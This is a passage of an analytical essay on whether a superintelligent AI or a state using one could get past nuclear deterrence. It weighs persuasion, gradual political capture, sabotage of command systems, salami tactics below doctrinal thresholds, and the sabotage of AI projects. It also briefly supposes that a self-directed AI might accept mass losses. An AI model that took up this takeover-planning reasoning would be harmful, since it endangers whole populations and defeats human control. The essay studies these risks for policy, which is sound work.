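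The higher figure is misleading for established nuclear powers, because Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus never had a second-strike capability to lose. Even the 10 percent figure combines states that had held weapons for very different lengths of time. The ten states that built weapons had held them for a combined total of about 520 years by 2026, using rough start dates for those that kept their first weapons secret. One of the ten disarmed, which is a rate of about 0.2 percent a year, or roughly a 4 percent chance that a given state would disarm within 20 years.

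That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five or more. With a single event, the usual 95 percent range runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 percent a year, which puts the 20-year chance between 0.1 and 19 percent. The calculation also assumes that each year is an independent trial with the same odds, which is clearly false. All four disarmaments followed from the end of the Cold War, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

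The zero in the last row is also weak evidence. Even if each state had a 21 percent chance of losing its arsenal through foreign capture, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no cases among 13 states. Few foreign powers have made a serious attempt, and none had superintelligent help. The record can rule out the idea that nuclear states are easily talked into disarming by ordinary means, but it is almost no evidence of what a far more capable persuader could do.

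### How the war in Ukraine changed the lesson

In the 1990s, Ukraine was an encouraging example for a government considering disarmament. It had received money, international recognition and promises from three nuclear powers to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Möser, who also reviewed Budjeryn's book, calls the Budapest Memorandum "a profoundly useless document" and notes that it did not specify any consequences for breaking it.

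The many people who have concluded that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons probably exaggerate how much the weapons could have helped it. Ukraine would have needed to replace Moscow's launch controls and build an expensive industry to maintain the warheads, while losing much of the Western support it relied on in the 1990s. Budjeryn writes that a Ukraine that had refused to disarm would differ from today's Ukraine in more than having nuclear weapons. It might have been poorer and more isolated, and Russia might have attacked sooner.

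Governments nevertheless act on the simpler lesson, and the war has given them a second reason to value nuclear weapons. Russia's threats helped keep American troops out of Ukraine, so its arsenal protected it from intervention even though it was the aggressor, while Ukraine had no comparable protection. In the introduction to *On the Horizon* (2025), a collection of papers on nuclear policy, the editor Doreen Horschig argues that Russia's conduct during the war is making nuclear weapons central again to competition between the major powers. Belarus removed the commitment to non-nuclear status from its constitution in February 2022 and later accepted Russian nuclear weapons on its territory, though Russia controls them.

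Anyone who now asks a nuclear state to disarm in exchange for promises will have to explain why that state would not end up like Ukraine. A superintelligent persuader could offer better terms than the United States did in 1994, including technology that no one else could supply. But the precedent would still stand, and the more powerful the persuader became, the less the state could do if the persuader broke its promises.

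### Keeping the weapons but losing the enemy

Political capture requires only a change in whom a country's weapons are meant for, and such changes have been more common than disarmament. Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities, but neither plans its defences around that danger. China treated the United States as a leading enemy in the 1960s. After China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, relations with Washington improved, and Mao received Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972. China and the United States then cooperated against the Soviet Union while China continued to build its arsenal.

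That change came from shared interests and did not last once the shared enemy had gone. China is now expanding its nuclear forces with the United States in mind. Russia's friendliness was also temporary. In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reverse this in minutes. By 2022 Vladimir Putin was using the same arsenal to threaten the West. A state that captured a rival's government but left its weapons in place would have to keep every later government friendly. South Africa dismantled its bombs, so its later governments have none to use.

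One person's convictions can also weaken a deterrent without changing the arsenal. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the Labour Party from 2015 to 2020, said he would never use nuclear weapons, although his party's 2017 manifesto supported renewing the submarines that carry them. If he had become prime minister, he could have kept the whole arsenal and still ordered the submarines not to fire in his letters of last resort. He had opposed nuclear weapons for decades, so no foreign power needed to persuade him. An attacker could have tried to help him win, but because he stated his views openly, voters and colleagues had a chance to stop him.

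A government that is friendly with a foreign power may still be ready to retaliate against it. On 25 January 1995, when Yeltsin was on good terms with Clinton and depended on Western loans, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile from an American submarine, so Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, and consulted his military chiefs. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators.

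## Whether a gradual takeover would stay below the nuclear threshold

Political capture is safe for the attacker only if the rival's leaders never face a step that seems worth a nuclear war. Amodei worries that an attacker could use AI propaganda to take over a country without ever taking such a step. For that to happen, salami tactics, in which each step is too small to provoke retaliation, would have to work against a nuclear power.

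Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's communist leader after the Second World War, made the term "salami tactics" famous by boasting that he had cut away his opponents slice by slice. His party won only 17 percent of the vote in November 1945. It then discredited, arrested or absorbed its rivals one group at a time, and by 1949 voters had only one list of candidates, which the party controlled. But Soviet troops were in Hungary throughout, and Hungary had no nuclear weapons, so nobody there could have made the takeover dangerous for Moscow.

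### Why small steps are hard to deter

Nuclear threats work badly against small steps because carrying them out would do far more harm than the step itself. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

A nuclear state can still make small steps risky for an attacker without launching anything. Suppose a country values everything it has at 100 points and would lose all of it in a nuclear war. Starting that war over a 5-point slice would make no sense, but accepting up to a 5 percent risk of war would be worthwhile if putting its forces on alert would save the slice. If the attacker pressed on through 20 such alerts, each carrying a 5 percent risk, the total chance of war would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Salami tactics therefore keep an attacker safe only if the target gives up most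 slices without resisting or doesn't notice losing them.

The target may also judge a step by what it expects to come next. If its leader thinks that conceding the first slice creates an even chance of losing the other 95 points, the expected loss is 52.5 points, and a much greater risk of war could seem worthwhile. Leaders differ in how far ahead they look. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that the decision to escalate often depends on arbitrary perceptions of regime survival, domestic politics and personal honour, which an attacker would find hard to measure.

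The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of small steps against a nuclear power. Western governments sent Ukraine rocket artillery, then modern tanks, then fighter aircraft, each time after hesitating over Russian warnings. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. That November the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, although Moscow had warned that this would change the nature of the conflict. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of these steps.

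Even so, American officials could not tell in advance where the threshold was. They later told reporters that in October 2022 they had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson the next month without using nuclear weapons. Nobody can tell from this whether the officials overestimated the risk or the world was lucky. None of the steps threatened to remove Vladimir Putin from power, so the war is little evidence of how he would respond to political capture.

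### Published thresholds

Nuclear states publish some of the conditions under which they might use their weapons. Russia revised its conditions on 19 November 2024 and now reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that creates "a critical threat" to its own or Belarus's sovereignty or territorial integrity (Russian Federation, 2024). The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*).

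The sovereignty clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine applies only to aggression with conventional weapons, so it does not cover a bought election or a bribed minister. Another condition fits subversion closely because it does not mention weapons. Under it, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an adversary acts against critical state or military infrastructure whose failure would disrupt a nuclear response. A cyberattack or sabotage by a recruited technician could meet that condition.

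*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, not as a sign that nuclear use had become more likely. Later events support this view. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers, part of Russia's nuclear forces. That arguably met the condition on infrastructure, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. The published conditions permit nuclear use but don't require it. Nor do they guarantee restraint, because Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles of deterrence.

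The United States deliberately keeps its nuclear threshold vague. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include, but are not limited to, non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the systems that command those forces and warn of attack. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that this policy was "very good" and that there would be no new formal review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

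The Pentagon has been reviewing its nuclear forces. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Colby wants more limited nuclear options because a president might refuse to order a huge strike whose consequences were out of proportion to the dispute. Smaller weapons could make a nuclear threat over a modest step more credible, but they could also tempt a president to use one in a dispute that would otherwise have stayed conventional.

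China's stated policy is the least ambiguous. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response even to a foreign takeover that is about to succeed. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) calls the document China's most definitive statement on the subject in some 20 years, though the document explains little about why China is building so many more weapons. An attacker would be unwise to rely on the promise, because the party leaders who made it could drop it if they were about to lose power.

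North Korea's conditions for using nuclear weapons come closest to covering political capture. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons* describes the five conditions in the country's 2022 law. Three concern actual or imminent attacks, nuclear or otherwise, on the leadership or on strategic targets. A fourth allows nuclear use to keep a war from spreading or dragging on. The fifth applies to any situation that "causes a catastrophic crisis to the existence of the state", and Kim Jong Un could decide that a foreign-backed uprising was such a situation.

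| State | Conventional attack | Interference with nuclear command | Propaganda or a foreign-backed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Possible, if it critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Possible, if it would disrupt a nuclear response | Not mentioned |
| United States | Possible in extreme circumstances | Possible in extreme circumstances | Not mentioned, but the list is open |
| China | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
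| North Korea | Possible | Possible, if part of an attack | Possible, as a crisis for the state's existence |

Three of these four states could thus use nuclear weapons in response to interference with nuclear command, but only North Korea has a condition for nuclear use broad enough to clearly include a takeover by political means. Published doctrine therefore gives some support to the claim that political capture could stay below the nuclear threshold, but it is strong evidence against the same claim about subversion.

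### Noticing and attributing a takeover

A government has to recognise a takeover before it can respond, and it may notice the effects long before it can explain them. It can easily see that a party friendly to a foreign power has won an election or that several cautious generals have retired. But ordinary politics also produces such events, so the government must work out whether somebody arranged them and, if so, who.

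Cyberattacks can be just as ambiguous. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that the results of training a large AI model are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which would help hide sabotage. But an attacker who wants to control a network for years must stay inside it, and Winter-Levy warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that persistent access risks detection.

Steps that are each deniable can still look suspicious together. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is trying to take it over. It then learns of an event that would be four times as likely if the rival were doing so, such as an unexplained payment to a minister. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. A second independent event of the same kind raises it to 64 percent, and a third to 88 percent. None of the three would convince a court, but a leader deciding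 whether to raise the alert level does not need that much proof. A state known to have superintelligence would also be under more suspicion from the start.

The same reasoning can mislead a government that treats related events as independent or sees foreign plots everywhere. Putin called Ukraine's 2014 revolution a Western-backed coup, although huge numbers of Ukrainians had joined the protests for their own reasons. Russia responded by seizing Crimea. A leader may therefore use force against a largely imaginary takeover, but Putin did not use nuclear weapons, and the government that fell was not his own.

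### An imagined takeover

The following sequence shows where discovery might change a nuclear-armed government's decision. The steps and their timing are invented.

| Year | What the attacker does | What the target might do on discovering it | Would it consider nuclear use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys newspapers and funds research institutes through proxies | Close them and expel diplomats | No |
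| 2 | Sells cheap AI services on which ministries come to depend | Ban or replace the services | No |
| 3 | Secretly funds friendly politicians and helps sympathetic officials win promotion | Arrest them, annul an election or impose sanctions | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Sabotages factories and AI laboratories in ways that look like accidents | Sabotage the attacker's industry in return | Only if the exchange escalates |
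| 5 | Tampers with warning and command systems and recruits officers | Disperse its forces and prepare for a first strike | Yes |
| 6 | Helps a friendly faction seize the government and replace the generals | Resist with whatever forces remain loyal | Yes, while opponents of the faction control weapons |
| 7 | Obtains territory or disarmament from the new government | Protest, with little power to do more | Only if some officers have kept weapons |

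For the first three years, the target has much better responses than nuclear war. It can close a newspaper or arrest a politician, whereas destroying the attacker's cities would get the target destroyed in return and would not remove any of the attacker's agents. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons were similarly of little use during its retreat from 1989 to 1991.

The fifth year changes the decision because tampering with nuclear command looks like preparation for an attack. Discovery would also change how the target understood the previous four years. Suppose the tampering lasts two years, with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, and one discovery in ten leads to nuclear war. The total risk of nuclear war is then about 1.9 percent. In the game from the section on deterrence theory, an attacker who gained 10 points from success and lost 100 in a nuclear war could accept that risk.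 If the loss were 1,000 points, the plan would average about −9 points and the attacker could not accept it.

An attacker that only wants political capture could leave out the fifth year, because it does not need the rival's nuclear command to fail, but it could not leave out the sixth. A leader who is about to be overthrown might threaten to launch unless the attacker calls off its allies, and the threat would be easier to believe if he expected to die anyway. Other dictators know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and that rebels killed him in 2011, during a NATO air campaign that helped them win. An elected president who expects to retire after losing office has much less reason to make such a threat.

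Nuclear use may therefore never be sensible for the country as a whole, but at some point it could well seem sensible to a particular leader. An attacker could reduce this danger by offering that leader a comfortable exile, provided he believed the offer.

### Protecting the command system and the leader

A government that fears these methods can isolate its nuclear command system from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib think the simplicity of nuclear weapons already helps, because the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although an attacker might still reach the systems that transmit orders. Isolation also makes those systems harder to repair and update, and it doesn't stop a disloyal officer who already works inside. Cutting back communications with submarines as well may leave crews without the information they need to recognise a false alarm, as happened aboard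 B-59 in 1962.

Leaders can also restrict who may speak to them, keep sources of warning that do not share software, and require a named person to vouch for important reports. These rules make deception harder, but a leader who speaks only to a small trusted circle depends more heavily on it, which is already a weakness of autocracies. He may also dismiss a true message. If General Li had assumed that every American reassurance was manipulation, Milley's calls in 2020 and 2021 could not have calmed anyone.

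### Making retaliation harder to stop

A government can spread launch authority so that turning or killing one leader is not enough to prevent retaliation. North Korea seems to be doing this. Its constitution of March 2026 allows Kim to delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the command that runs the nuclear forces. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), which reports the change, calls it highly probable that the provision only makes existing plans public. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* suggests that Kim may want to be able to retaliate even if South Korea carries out its plans to strike his missiles and headquarters.

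The 2022 law requires an automatic strike if an attack endangers Kim's command, whereas the constitution says only that he may delegate launch authority. The constitution's wording suggests officers with standing orders more than a machine. Kim could avoid the danger of giving others launch authority in peacetime by delegating it only in a crisis, but a leader whom an enemy had persuaded would not delegate it at all.

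Each additional person who can launch may also do so by mistake or without permission. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 a year for each person, the chance of at least one such launch over 50 years is about 0.5 percent with one person and about 9.5 percent with 20 (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Requiring several people to agree would reduce this danger but make subversion easier.

Automation removes those people altogether. Besides systems that launch unless someone regularly cancels them, Goldstein and Salib describe a cruder threat, in which a weaker state hides nuclear weapons in a remote place and promises to explode them there if a stronger state tries to destroy it. Missile defences would be useless because enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would harm the attacker too. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because these measures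 would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* raises the same objection to North Korea's automatic strikes.

Automation can increase the danger of nuclear war even if it deters perfectly. Suppose that without it, a rival has a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching a nuclear attack. An automatic system that reduces this chance to zero but has a 0.2 percent chance each year of starting a war by mistake would double the danger. These numbers are also invented, but false alarms have happened several times, and no nuclear state has suffered a nuclear attack.

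Deterrence does not require retaliation to be certain. In the earlier game, an attack was worth 10 − 110*q* points, where *q* was the probability of retaliation. Raising *q* from 90 to 99 percent lowers the value of an attack from −89 to −98.9 points, but the attacker would be deterred in either case. Even if persuasion or subversion could block every ordinary order to retaliate, a separate backup with only a 20 percent chance of working would leave the attack worth −12 points. Sealed instructions on a few submarines might provide that chance without a machine that can launch by itself.

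Automation is also poorly suited to stopping political capture, because sensors can detect nuclear explosions but not whether a government is taking orders from abroad. A system that launched only after detecting explosions would never respond to a takeover that involved none. If the system instead launched unless officials regularly cancelled it, the new government would be in charge of cancelling the launch.

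The United States has rejected full automation. In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed the promise to keep a human "in the loop", according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

### Attacking the rival's AI projects first

A state could instead try to stop its rival from getting superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that nuclear powers will sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power, and that fear of sabotage will discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin with espionage and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider war, though they think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Burying data centres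 would not solve the defender's problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies could still get in.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are personal judgements. One reason to doubt the first claim is that even a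 superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Salami tactics are a problem for this countermeasure too, because the leading state could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single expansion seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that an unclear red line can still deter. In his example, Russia does not know exactly what would get its aircraft shot down near NATO territory, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. The saboteur could also begin with small attacks to show that it was serious. A gradual takeover might need only what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A rival might not recognise a project with that aim as one it had to stop.

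Sabotage meant to prevent a war could start one. Under American policy, an attack on infrastructure is a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, so missiles fired at an American data centre might bring a nuclear response. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might still gamble on a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, believing it could contain the war that followed. The rival would also have to attack before the AI project succeeded, so it might start a war over an AI that would never have worked.

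### An attacker cannot rehearse

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker cannot safely test malicious software on a rival's real nuclear network and would have to build a copy, which could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Persuasion is even harder to test, because the only way to find out whether a president would refuse to retaliate after losing a city is to destroy the city.

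An attacker would need many realistic tests to be confident that its target is unlikely to retaliate, but it cannot carry out any. In the earlier game, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 11. To be 95 percent confident of that, the attacker would need 32 independent tests in which the target never retaliated. If it stood to lose 1,000 points instead of 100, it would need about 300.

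A superintelligence could simulate the president thousands of times, but the extra runs would not reveal an error common to all of them. If the simulation were built on the false assumption that grief would make him cautious, every run would repeat the mistake.

The attacker would also find it hard to tell whether the officers it had recruited were working for it or helping their own state deceive it. In the Second World War, British intelligence controlled virtually all of Germany's agents in Britain, and the Germans went on trusting their reports. A nuclear state could tell a few officers to accept a foreign bribe, or move officers between posts at short notice. These measures could make the attacker doubt all its recruits, even if the state had not found every real traitor. They require few resources and, unlike automation, do not make a launch by mistake more likely.

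Political capture still allows trial and error. If a friendly minister dismissed a hostile general, that would not prove the minister could make the armed forces surrender their weapons, but the attacker would have tested his influence without risking its own cities.

Some attackers might go ahead despite poor odds, as Nixon did against Chile's government in 1970. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI acting for itself might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if surviving copies could rebuild. The essayist replied that a government whose economy no longer needed human workers might also become less careful with their lives.
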